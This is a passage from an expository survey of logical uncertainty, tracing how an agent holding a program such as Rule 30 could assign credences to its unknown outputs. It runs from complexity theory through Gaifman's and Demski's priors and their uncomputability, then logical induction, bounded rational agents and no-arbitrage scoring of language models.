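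Running the program and counting its steps always gives the right answer, and takes only somewhat longer than the limit. So if a program reads any text, runs it as a program for up to 2ⁿ steps and reports the result, no other program can give the same outputs for every text much faster. A holder whose world ran on this program, with the text as the world's starting state, could know everything about how its world works and still have no general way to predict the result much sooner than it happened. The theorem also helps to show that no polynomial-time algorithm plays perfect chess on boards of every size.

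The theorem shows only that every fast predictor fails on some texts. A fast predictor might still be right about most of them, which would be enough for many bets. The theorem also does not apply to every program that seems hard to predict, and nobody has shown that it applies to Rule 30.

### Families and single questions

Definitions of feasibility based on how running time grows work poorly for single questions. Aaronson gives the example of ordinary chess. Playing perfectly on an 8 × 8 board might take about 10⁶⁰ steps, but this number is fixed, so it counts as polynomial. An algorithm with a limit of n¹⁵ steps also counts as feasible. The row number 10¹² has 40 binary digits, so the limit for this question is 40¹⁵ steps, slightly more than 10²⁴, which is enough for the whole 32-million-year run.

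Aaronson replies that examples like this are uncommon. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps would be useless in practice, and one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be fast for any ordinary n, but the algorithms people find are rarely like either. This is a good reason to use growth as a guide to which problems are hard, but it doesn't settle whether a particular agent knows the colour of a particular cell.

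How hard a question seems also depends on which family of questions it is placed in. "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs both to the family of questions about whether large numbers are composite, which people find hard, and to the family about numbers that end in 0, which they find easy. Aaronson concludes that to know the answer, the agent must have a fast method for some family and recognise that the question belongs to it. This seems right for the second cell from the right in Rule 30. But recognising the family takes thought too, and the definition doesn't limit how much. Aaronson thinks complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, except in the limiting case where questions grow without bound.

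### Hardness that nobody has proved

Most claims that a problem is infeasible rest on assumptions. The best known is that P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If P = NP, solutions that are easy to check are also fairly easy to find.

Kurt Gödel raised essentially this question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, asking how quickly a machine could decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Trying all the possibilities takes about 2ⁿ steps, but checking a given proof is fast. If P = NP and the algorithm for finding proofs were practical, someone who has a program could find a proof of any fact the program entails, if a reasonably short one exists. This might include whether Rule 30's centre column ever starts repeating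 for good.

Almost all complexity theorists assume that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open in June 2026. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that researchers can't even rule out a quadratic-time algorithm for satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. No one has proved the existence of pseudorandom generators either, which are fast programs whose output no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses.

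Assumptions like these can turn out to be false. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to 0, and the textbook algorithm takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the standard method takes about n³ steps. After decades without a substantial improvement, many researchers adopted the hypotheses that no algorithm could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, discovered the algorithm, which the two authors then simplified and strengthened.

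Researchers had shown that a fast algorithm for a problem about triangles in networks would also give fast algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths. They took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. The new algorithm solves a version of the triangle problem, so the same results now give faster algorithms for the other two. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success.

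For a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the number of steps by only about 1%, ignoring constants. The input would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the change to halve the steps. Both problems were already in P, so anyone who counts all polynomial-time computation as feasible can ignore the change. The result also leaves the main assumption about satisfiability intact, since nobody has an algorithm that solves satisfiability in even 1.99999ⁿ steps.

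The 3SUM case shows why a definition of knowledge should depend on the methods an agent has, not on the methods that exist. A faster algorithm for 3SUM was always possible, but nobody could use it until 2026. There may also be a fast method for Rule 30's centre column, but its existence doesn't help a holder who lacks it name the trillionth colour. None of these definitions gives that holder a credence to bet with in the meantime.

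## 2004 to 2015: the search for computable probabilities over mathematics

The holder still needs a credence for the cells it has not computed. One ambitious solution would be a single program that takes any sentence of arithmetic and returns a credence, with all the credences together obeying the probability axioms. Arithmetic can describe the run of any program, so this program would cover the centre cell of row 10¹², whether the centre column eventually repeats forever, and every question about every other program. Between 2004 and 2015 researchers proposed several rules of roughly this kind, many of them building on work that the logician Haim Gaifman began in the 1960s. None was both coherent and computable, and theorems from June 2026 explain why.

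### Gaifman's condition

The three axioms of coherence say little about sentences that begin "for all". In 1964 Gaifman added a condition that ties such a sentence to its instances:

P(for all n, F(n)) = the limit of P(F(0) and F(1) and ... and F(n)) as n grows

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, applied it to a language that combines ordinary arithmetic with empirical statements such as "toss 13 lands heads". All possible worlds share the same arithmetic but differ in how the tosses land. With a fair coin, the credence that the first n tosses all land heads is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the credence that every toss lands heads must be 0.

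The condition also explains how instances can confirm a generalisation. Suppose an agent starts with credence 0.01 that a coin has two heads and 0.99 that it is fair. Its credence that every toss will land heads starts at 0.01, rises to about 0.91 after ten heads in a row, and exceeds 0.9999 after twenty. In general, the credence after n instances is P(all) divided by P(the first n). Gaifman's condition makes P(the first n) shrink towards P(all), so the credence approaches 1 unless it started at 0. Gaifman and Snir call a prior (a set of credences held before any evidence) dogmatic if it assigns 0 to a consistent sentence, because no evidence can then change the agent's mind. They also prove that avoiding dogmatism over wider classes of sentences requires a prior that is harder to define.

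In this framework, every true arithmetical sentence has credence 1 and every false one has credence 0. This wasn't a problem for Gaifman and Snir, who were studying uncertainty about tosses and measurements. But it leaves someone who holds the program with nothing to be uncertain about, because arithmetic determines the colour of every cell.

### Coherence over a limited set

Gaifman turned to uncertainty about arithmetic in a 2004 paper, *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements*. One example is Marin Mersenne, who believed in the seventeenth century that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. In 1903 a mathematician showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Mersenne's belief, together with his other beliefs about multiplication, implied that 0 = 1, but it would be harsh to call him irrational for missing this.

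Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* describes the proposal as giving an agent credences only for a finite set of sentences, and requiring those credences to be consistent with one another only as far as can be deduced using sentences in the set. Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note on a December 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, gives a version of this requirement in which two equivalent sentences need the same credence only if their equivalence can be proved using sentences in the set.

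The holder may therefore have any credence for the trillionth centre cell if its set leaves out the cells in between, much as Garber's agent could if its language treated the program as a single unit. Unlike Garber's agent, Gaifman's doesn't have to be certain of a long tautology unless the set also contains the steps of its proof. This avoids Eells's objection, but somebody still has to choose the set.

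### Theories made of random sentences

Abram Demski's 2012 proposal covers all sentences at once. It builds a theory by chance:

1. Generate a random sentence from a grammar that makes short sentences more likely than long ones.
2. Discard it if it contradicts the sentences accepted so far. Otherwise accept it.
3. Repeat forever.

The credence in a sentence is the probability that this process eventually accepts it. The process never accepts a contradiction, so contradictions have credence 0. A provable sentence never contradicts anything already accepted, so the process accepts it whenever it is drawn. With endless draws it is certain to be drawn, so its credence is 1. If a sentence is neither provable nor refutable, the process eventually accepts either it or its negation, but never both, so the two credences add up to 1.

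Step 2 is difficult because no program can always tell whether some sentences contradict one another. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* points out that carrying out the process exactly would require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers every question about whether a program halts. Demski therefore gives an approximation that draws sentences until it reaches either the sentence in question or its negation, records which, and starts again. It spends only a limited time looking for contradictions, but the limit rises with each new sample. Enough searching will find any contradiction, so the proportion of samples that end with the sentence rather than its negation approaches the exact credence.

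A holder could start each sample with the text of its program. Either "the trillionth centre cell is black" or "the trillionth centre cell is not black" contradicts that text, but finding out which by running the program directly takes about 10²⁴ steps. Until then, the holder's credence depends largely on which sentence the grammar generates more often. If the grammar puts "not" in front of a sentence one time in ten, the first sentence comes up ten times as often as the second, and the holder's credence in black is about 0.91. If the language instead had a word for white and expressed black as "not white", the credence in black would be about 0.09.

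Demski expected the approximation to do better where there is evidence. It treats a sentence whose proof is too long to find like one that has no proof, and evaluates it by how well it fits what the agent has observed. But the definition doesn't guarantee sensible credences about a computation before it is run. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that any method that guarantees only eventual coherence can give a sentence about a computation arbitrary credences until it has carried out the computation, and the correct credence from then on.

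Even the exact version of Demski's prior handles statistics badly. Hahn reports an example from the computer scientist Paul Christiano. Suppose an agent learns that exactly 90% of 10¹⁰⁰ logically unrelated sentences are true. Its credence in each should be about 0.9. Demski's process instead accepts or rejects sentences as if by tossing a fair coin until it has rejected 10% of them, which happens after about 2 × 10⁹⁹ sentences, and must then accept all the rest. Sentences with short descriptions tend to come up early, so the agent's credence in them is about 0.5. If the sentences described successive rows of some pattern, the agent would have a credence of about 0.5 in the one about row 10¹² only because that number is short to write.

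### Learning that something never happens

Demski acknowledged another fault, which is that an agent's credence in a generalisation need not approach 1 as the agent sees more instances of it. The random process may accept "some number lacks F" early on and then accept F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on forever. No finite number of instances contradicts "some number lacks F", because the exception could always be a later number.

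*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter and three colleagues, starts with a list of things a prior should do, including learning from instances. They turned the list into technical requirements, among them Gaifman's condition, and proved that some priors meet them all. Apart from a brief outlook at the end, they left open how a reasoning machine might approximate such a prior.

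Will Sawin and Demski found an obstacle to any such approximation in July 2013. It involves two kinds of sentence. A Π₁ sentence states that every number passes some test that a program can carry out. "This program never halts" is one, because it states that the program is still running at every step. A Π₂ sentence states that for every number there is another such that the pair passes such a test. "Rule 30's centre column never starts repeating for good" is one, because it states that for every starting row and every period, some later row breaks the repetition.

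Sawin and Demski's *Computable probability distributions which converge* (2014) proves that if a computable method's credences approach 1 for every true Π₁ sentence, and meet some plausible coherence requirements, then they approach arbitrarily low values for some true Π₂ sentences. To see how this can happen, suppose the method issues a series of credences for each sentence, and these settle towards coherent limits. Gödel's technique for making sentences refer to themselves gives a sentence S that states "The method's credence in S is below 0.01 infinitely often."

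If S were false, the credence in it would stay at 0.01 or above from some step n onwards. The sentence stating this for that n would be a true Π₁ sentence, so the method's credence in it would approach 1. Since that sentence entails that S is false, the credence in S would approach 0. It would then eventually stay below 0.01, which would make S true, a contradiction. So S is true, and the credence in it settles at 0.01 or lower. The same argument works for any threshold above 0. It leaves open whether such a method would go wrong about a much more ordinary sentence, such as one about Rule 30's centre column.

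### Giving up some consistency

Christiano's *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics* (2014) accepts that a bounded reasoner's credences will not be fully consistent and proposes a tractable algorithm. It describes the main difficulty as deciding how far to relax the demands of logic, since an agent that relaxes them too much can no longer draw useful inferences or learn properly from evidence. Christiano also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, so an observation can count as evidence about mathematics. A holder who saw a trusted computer print "black" for a distant cell could therefore learn from that output.

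At the 2013 workshop Christiano had also suggested choosing, among the coherent credences over a finite set, those that maximise a quantity resembling entropy. Entropy measures how evenly credences are spread. If the holder's set does not connect the rule to the trillionth cell, and gives "black" and "not black" equal weight, the method selects 0.5. Unlike coherence alone, it gives a reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.97. However, it would also select 0.5 for a column that had been black in 90% of the rows computed so far, unless the set connected those rows with the next one. Hahn describes all the workshop's ideas as unfinished. In *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein still reported that there was no satisfactory theory of reasoning about a known program with an unknown output.

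### Credence that collapses into truth

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted probabilities over a language rich enough for science, in a form that a learning machine could use. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) ask how close anyone could get to this goal. They take the first demand to require at least the language of arithmetic, and the second to require, ideally, that the probabilities be computable.

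They first show that Gaifman's condition leaves no room for uncertainty about arithmetic. Suppose an agent's credences are coherent, give credence 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) and meet the condition. The proof works upwards from simple sentences:

1. Take a sentence of the form "some number passes this test", where a program can carry out the test. If it is true, checking the right number proves it, so it has credence 1. If it is false, each number's failure is provable, so "one of the numbers from 0 to n passes" has credence 0 for every n. By Gaifman's condition the whole sentence then has credence 0.
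2. The credence in a negation is 1 minus the credence in the original sentence. So the credence in "no number passes this test" is also 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
3. Now put "some number is such that" in front of sentences of the second kind. If the result is true, one of its instances has credence 1. If it is false, all its instances have credence 0, and the condition again makes the whole sentence 0. Repeating these steps covers every alternation of "some" and "all".

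The agent's credence in any arithmetical sentence therefore equals that sentence's truth value. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true arithmetical sentences, since one could use such a formula to write a sentence stating its own untruth. If arithmetic could define the agent's credences, "has credence 1" would be such a formula. Arithmetic can define anything a program can compute, so no program can compute these credences.

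Mercier and colleagues also prove that Gaifman's condition is unavoidable if every possible world contains only the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. To doubt a true sentence of the form "this program never halts", a coherent agent has to allow for worlds with numbers larger than all the ordinary ones, where the program halts after one of those larger numbers of steps.

Gaifman and Snir knew that arithmetic could not fully define their priors. They counted a prior as definable if arithmetic could define its values for simple empirical sentences, which determine all its other values. Mercier and colleagues reply that this defines credences only for sentences with almost no arithmetic in them, which defeats the purpose of a rich language.

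### Guesses that settle at no known time

Mercier and colleagues make the problem easier by dropping Gaifman's condition. They keep only two requirements, that every theorem of Peano arithmetic has credence 1 and that credences add when two sentences are provably incompatible. To construct a prior, they go through a list of all sentences and accept each one unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case they accept its negation. Accepted sentences have credence 1 and the rest have credence 0. Averaging several such priors, built from different assumptions about observations, gives credences between 0 and 1.

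This prior is *computable in the limit*. A program can't compute it outright, because no program can always determine that a sentence will never be refuted, but it can make guesses and revise them. The simplest example is guessing whether a given program halts. The first guess is that it doesn't, and the guess changes if the program stops when run. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but until it changes, we can't know whether it is final. For the prior, a program provisionally accepts each sentence and searches for refutations. When it finds one, it switches to the sentence's negation and reconsiders the later sentences on the list. Its guess about any one sentence changes only finitely many times, but it can't determine when the last change has happened.

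Statisticians also rely on results about limits, as when they treat a large sample as infinite. Mercier and colleagues answer that statisticians often know how quickly their estimates improve. Here, the current guess could be far from the final credence, and no one can tell whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues consider such a prior useless to finite beings.

Their last theorem is that coherent priors can't be any more accessible than this. If a program could compute one to any desired accuracy, we could go through the list of sentences again and at each step keep either the sentence or its negation, whichever the program first shows to have positive credence together with everything kept so far. At least one always does, because the two credences add up to the credence of everything kept so far, which is positive. This procedure would compute a complete and consistent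 theory containing Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. Nor can a program produce only lower bounds that converge to the credences. A lower bound on the credence in a sentence's negation gives an upper bound on the credence in the sentence, so such a program could also compute the credences to any desired accuracy.

### What this leaves a holder

Coherent credences in sentences about Rule 30's individual cells are computable. The holder of the program runs it as far as the row in question and assigns credence 1 to the cell's actual colour. For the trillionth row, this takes 32 million years, and the method gives no credence before the answer is known.

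Even that method fails for arbitrary programs, because the holder may wait forever for a program that never stops. A variant of the halting argument shows that no other method works either. If a rule always returned a coherent credence in finite time, someone could write a program that uses the rule to find the credence that the program itself will answer "yes", then answers "no" if that credence is above 0.5 and "yes" otherwise. This program always halts, so its answer is provable, and a coherent rule must assign that answer credence 1. But the rule assigns it at most 0.5, which is a contradiction.

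A holder can still have a credence about one particular question, such as whether Rule 30's centre column ever settles into a repeating cycle. For any single sentence, some one-line program prints a coherent credence, but, as with algorithmic knowledge, that program is useless to a holder who can't identify it.

A theory of the holder's credences therefore has to give something up, such as a rich language or computability. Gaifman's 2004 proposal uses only a limited set of sentences. This lets a program compute coherent credences, but the set leaves out most of what the holder might want to ask. The exact versions of Demski's and Hutter's priors are not computable. *Inductive Coherence* describes credences like these as what a reasoner might arrive at by thinking forever, so they can't guide a bet that closes tomorrow.

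The remaining option is to stop requiring coherence at every moment, as Good had done with evolving probabilities. Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that an agent who has learned A, and has learned that A implies B, be certain of B. This is essentially Garber's condition (K*), which still allows the holder to have a credence of 0.97 in black. Garrabrant and colleagues took this option in *Logical Induction* in 2016. Their method produces credences that are computable every day and become coherent only in the limit.

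## 2016: logical induction

I. J. Good let credences change through thinking alone, but his theory didn't determine how they should change. Garrabrant and colleagues propose a condition on the whole sequence of an agent's credences. They treat each credence as a price and require that no quickly computable trading strategy can make unlimited money at those prices while risking only a limited amount. A sequence of prices that meets this condition is called a *logical inductor*, and they give an algorithm that produces one.

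### Shares in sentences

As in the Dutch book argument, the agent's credence in a sentence is the price at which it must buy or sell a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day the agent posts a new price for every sentence, and these daily price lists make up the *market*.

A program called the *deductive process* outputs a growing list of theorems. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem that has a proof in Peano arithmetic of at most n characters. The colour of each Rule 30 cell eventually appears on the list, because running Rule 30 as far as that cell amounts to a proof, but the colour of a distant cell appears very late.

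A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling. Its orders on day n can depend on all the prices up to and including that day's. A trader is *efficient* if it computes its orders in a number of steps polynomial in n, so it is allowed more computing time each day.

A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Without this rule, a trader could buy a share in the sentence "a share in this sentence costs less than 50 cents today" at any price below 50 cents and sell one at any other price. It would always win, and no price would stop it from trading. If its orders have to shift gradually from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it does neither. The algorithm depends on such prices existing.

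### What counts as exploitation

Some sentences stay unproved for a long time, and others forever, so the definition needs a way to value a trader's shares in unproved sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every open *world*, meaning every assignment of true and false to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem published so far true. Many of these worlds are impossible, like those Hintikka admitted in 1975, and the deductive process gradually eliminates them. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth never falls below some fixed amount in any open world on any day, but has no upper limit.

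Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears on the list, all the trader's shares are worthless in some open world. From then on, every share is worth $1 in every open world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, having risked only a limited amount.

A trader can also profit without finding out which sentences are true, as in an ordinary Dutch book. If shares of "the cell is black" and "the cell is white" cost 40 cents each, a trader can buy one of each for 80 cents. The pair is worth $1 in every open world once the deductive process has published that the cell is exactly one of those colours.

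A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it, and a single profitable bet doesn't count as exploitation. Efficient traders fall between the bookmaker in the usual Dutch book argument, who has unlimited logical skill, and the one in Hacking's, who knows only what the agent knows. They can use a pattern that the agent has never noticed if a polynomial-time program can use it.

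### The algorithm

The algorithm has to defeat infinitely many traders at once. It does so by combining them into one large trader and choosing prices at which the combination can't profit:

1. It lists every efficient trader. Since no general method can tell whether a program runs in polynomial time, the list pairs every program with every polynomial and stops the program after that many steps. A program that hasn't produced valid orders by then makes no trade that day.
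2. For every trader and every whole-dollar budget, it makes a copy of the trader that can't lose more than the budget. When an order could exceed what the copy has left in some open world, the algorithm scales the order down. Winnings increase what the copy can spend.
3. It adds up the orders of all the copies, giving the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. With these weights, the whole pool can never lose more than $2. Only the first n traders take part on day n, which keeps the calculation finite.
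4. It looks for prices at which the pool gains almost nothing in any world, and posts them.

Brouwer's fixed point theorem shows that suitable prices exist. The proof adjusts a list of prices for the sentences the pool trades by adding to each price the number of shares the pool would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and cutting the result off at 0 and 1. Because the pool's orders vary continuously with the prices, the theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, for each sentence, the pool either makes no trade, buys shares at $1 or sells them at $0, and none of these can earn it anything.

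For example, suppose that only two traders trade on a certain cell. At a price of p dollars for "black", one orders 2 × (0.6 − p) shares and the other orders 0.3 − p, where a negative order is a sale. Together they order 1.5 − 3p shares, which is zero at p = 0.5. At that price the first buys a fifth of a share and the second sells a fifth, so the pool holds nothing. If the cell turns out to be black, the first trader gains 10 cents and the second loses 10 cents, so the second has less money to move later prices.

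The exact solution may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the pool gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world on day n. These gains add up to less than $1 over all days.

No efficient trader can exploit this market. If one did, it would be on the list, and since its losses are limited, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to place the same orders and make unlimited profits. The pool receives a fixed fraction of those profits, and the other copies can lose at most $2 in total, so the pool's profits would be unlimited too. That is impossible, because the pool never gains as much as $1.

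### What the prices must do

Garrabrant and colleagues prove several dozen theorems about logical inductors, typically by describing a trader that would exploit any market without the property being proved. The theorems therefore apply to every market that meets the criterion, whichever algorithm produced it.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 and sell it at 60, gaining 20 cents each time without ever holding more than one share.

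The final prices are also coherent. If a theorem's price settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for its publication and then buy a share every day, gaining 10 cents each time. So the price of "the centre cell of row 10¹² is black" must settle at $1 if the cell is black and $0 if it isn't. Similarly, if A and B can't both be true and the price of "A or B" settled below the sum of their prices, a trader could profit every day by buying "A or B" and selling A and B separately.

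If a sentence has neither a proof nor a disproof, its price settles strictly between 0 and 1. If the price instead fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but would own more and more shares, each of which might still pay $1. So if arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove that Rule 30's centre column eventually repeats, the holder's credence in this will never approach certainty. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that their method, like any computable method that is coherent in the limit, can't always become certain of a true generalisation by checking instances.

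The theorem about *timely* belief is more important for a holder, because a method could have all these properties and still be useless before a proof arrives. Suppose a polynomial-time program writes one sentence a day, and every sentence is provable. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof takes vastly longer than n days to appear. Otherwise, a trader could buy a share whenever the day's sentence cost less than, say, 99 cents, wait for the proof, collect $1 and start again, risking at most $1 at a time and gaining at least a cent on every share.

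The sentences "the second cell from the right in row 10ⁿ is white" form such a sequence. A holder whose credences meet the criterion must eventually give these sentences high credence on the days they come up, long before a run could reach those rows. It doesn't need a general proof that the cell alternates. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but arithmetic can't prove this in general, the price of "its output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

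Similar results hold for halting. If a polynomial-time method lists programs that all halt, the price on day n of "the nth program halts" approaches $1. If the listed programs all run forever, the price on day n of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" approaches $0 for any computable function f, even when nobody could prove that the programs never halt.

Prices are also *calibrated* in a limited sense. If the market prices infinitely many sentences in a sequence at about 80 cents, each on its own day, and the fraction of these that are true converges, then it must converge to about 80%. If only 60% were true, a trader that sold a share each time would gain about 20 cents per share on average, provided it limited how many unsettled bets it held. But the fraction might never converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where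 the sentences in each group are all true or all false depending on a single hard-to-compute digit of pi. A credence of 0.5 is then sensible for each sentence, but the fraction true so far will be far from 50% at the end of almost every group.

Logical induction also works for programs designed to defeat its prices. The previous section described a program that looks up an agent's credence that it will answer "yes" and then gives the answer the agent considers less likely. If the nth such program uses the market's price on day n, that price approaches 50 cents as n grows. Traders would buy below 50 cents and sell above it, so the price gets too close to 50 cents for any efficient trader to tell which side it is on. After day n, anyone can compute the program's answer, and the price moves to $0 or $1.

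### The centre cell of row 10ⁿ

To get a credence for Rule 30's centre cells, suppose that on day n the holder must price the sentence "the centre cell of row 10ⁿ is black", so the trillionth row comes up on day 12. The sentence grows by only one digit a day, but running the rule directly takes about 10²ⁿ updates, which grows faster than any polynomial in n. By a theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, if the truth of these sentences looks random to the traders, with a long-run frequency of 1/2, then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 50 cents.

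*Logical Induction* defines "looks random" using *weightings*. A weighting gives each day a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers must add up to infinity. A polynomial-time program must produce the weighting, which may depend continuously on the market's prices. The theorem requires the weighted fraction of black cells to approach 1/2 for every such weighting. This means that no fast method can pick out an endless series of these rows in which black is more common, or less common, than white.

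If every day has a weight of 1, the assumption requires about half of the cells in rows 10, 100, 1,000 and so on to be black in the long run. Wolfram's count of the first billion cells is weak evidence even for this, because only eight of those cells are in the sequence. The assumption also rules out any method that computes these cells in a number of steps polynomial in n, because a weighting could use that method to select only black cells. Nobody has shown that Rule 30 lacks such a shortcut, so the assumption remains unproven. If a shortcut exists, the correct prices approach 0 and 1 instead.

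The assumption is stronger still because the weightings can use the market's prices, which can take much longer to compute than any trader is allowed. If day n's prices took more than 10²ⁿ steps to compute, the market could in principle have run Rule 30 to row 10ⁿ, and its prices might carry information about the cell. The cells therefore have to look random even given these prices. Row numbers that grow faster, such as 10, 10¹⁰, 10 to the power 10¹⁰ and so on, would be safer. The sentences would still be short, but running Rule 30 to those rows would soon be far beyond the market's computing power.

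If the assumption is true, a simple trader enforces the result. It buys whenever the price is below, say, 45 cents, and never holds more than one share's worth of undecided bets. About half of its purchases pay out, so it gains at least 5 cents a share on average. A similar trader sells above 55 cents. Both can have the frequency of 1/2 built in, because the algorithm's list contains traders for every fraction. Those with the wrong fraction eventually lose their money.

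But these traders win money very slowly. After buying a full share in the cell of row 10¹², a trader must wait for someone to finish a run of about 10²⁴ updates before it can bet that dollar again. It can split the share into smaller bets, but the total at risk stays the same. Garrabrant and colleagues use this delay to prove a stronger version of the theorem with a weaker assumption, in which the frequency has to be 1/2 only for weightings that are spread out in a similar way, with limited weight between a day and some much later one.

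### Limits and replies

The theorem describes what happens as n grows, but the trillionth row comes up on day 12, and the criterion doesn't determine the price on that day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices arbitrarily on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. A holder could therefore give the trillionth centre cell a credence of 0.97 for a million days and still meet the criterion.

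"Logical Induction" replies that a logical inductor always corrects such errors eventually. It adds that a single sentence belongs to many sequences. "This program outputs 17 on input 32" belongs to one sequence that varies the input and another that varies the output, and the theorems apply to both. This makes it harder for a market to misprice one sentence while pricing related ones well, but each theorem still allows any finite number of exceptions. Aaronson's account of knowledge had the same weakness with single questions. Unlike Garber's condition and the access tables, the criterion gives a holder a reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.97 as a general policy for distant centre cells, if those cells look random.

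There is also no general way to calculate how long the correction will take. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and compute a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were provable. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price is ever outside the margin after the computed day. An unprovable sentence's price settles below $1, so it would eventually fall outside one of these margins. No program can decide provability for every sentence of arithmetic, so the program we supposed cannot exist.

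The algorithm's running time is also enormous. Each day, it tests possible price lists one by one against every assignment of true and false to the sentences the pool trades. With 100 sentences, each list requires about 10³⁰ checks. The theorems are stated in terms of days rather than computing steps, so the holder might finish running Rule 30 to row 10¹² before the algorithm posted its prices for day 12.

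Another problem for Savage's bettor is that nobody can tell the algorithm to concentrate on a particular digit, and the algorithm has no way of deciding what is worth thinking about. In their 2017 summary, Garrabrant and colleagues add that it isn't very clear how the algorithm moves from one day's prices to the next, and that a more principled account of these individual updates may be possible.

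Garrabrant and colleagues didn't intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. No program can carry out Solomonoff's method, but its basic idea of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is common in statistics and machine learning. The researchers hope logical induction will be useful in the same way, perhaps with a small collection of very fast traders and approximate prices, but they leave this for others to test.

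### Acting on a guess

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes an agent that can read another program's source code and must decide whether to cooperate with it. Like a holder, the agent has the program without knowing its output, but it may have to act before it can prove what the program will do. Levine suggests logical induction as a precise way to assign credences to the program's possible actions before the agent has a proof.

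Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed a theory of such decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a sequence of decisions. In each one, it chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then receives the actual reward. For example, it might choose between 40 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some remote digit of pi is odd. The theory replaces traders with *hypotheses*, which are efficient programs that output a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it.

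The theory requires that, in the long run, the agent not expect more on average than it receives. If a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must also keep testing its recommendations, and may ignore it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent learns to value random-looking lotteries at their average payoff. If the hypotheses can't predict the digits better than chance, the agent will come to value the ticket at 50 cents and prefer it to the 40 cents.

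This is closer to what Savage wanted, because one of the options could be to pay for a computation. Over many similar bets, the agent could learn whether computing the digit is worth the cost. But it learns from rewards, so someone has to settle the bets. The theory is also about the long run and, like logical induction, doesn't determine what the agent should do in any single decision.

### Training language models against traders

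*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, September 2026) applied a much smaller version of the idea to language models. Its traders are limited in how many sentences they can combine in one bet, not in computing time. A model's score is the largest profit such a trader can guarantee by betting against the model's credences. Credences of 0.8 in a claim and 0.6 in its denial, for example, give a score of 0.2. Checking a model against bets on a fixed number of sentences takes polynomial time, but deciding whether all its credences are coherent is NP-complete.

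Dragonevskiy also argues that ordinary training to predict text can make a model's credence in a claim depend on how the question is worded. Suppose that half of the training text comes from an author who asserts the claim and half from one who denies it. The first author writes 70% of their text in one style and the rest in another, and the second author does the reverse. A model that predicts this text perfectly will have credence 0.7 in the claim when the question is in the first style and 0.3 when it is in the second. If the model trades at prices equal to its credences, a trader can buy a share in the claim for 30 cents, sell one for 70 and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. Training on more text of the same kind wouldn't remove the inconsistency.

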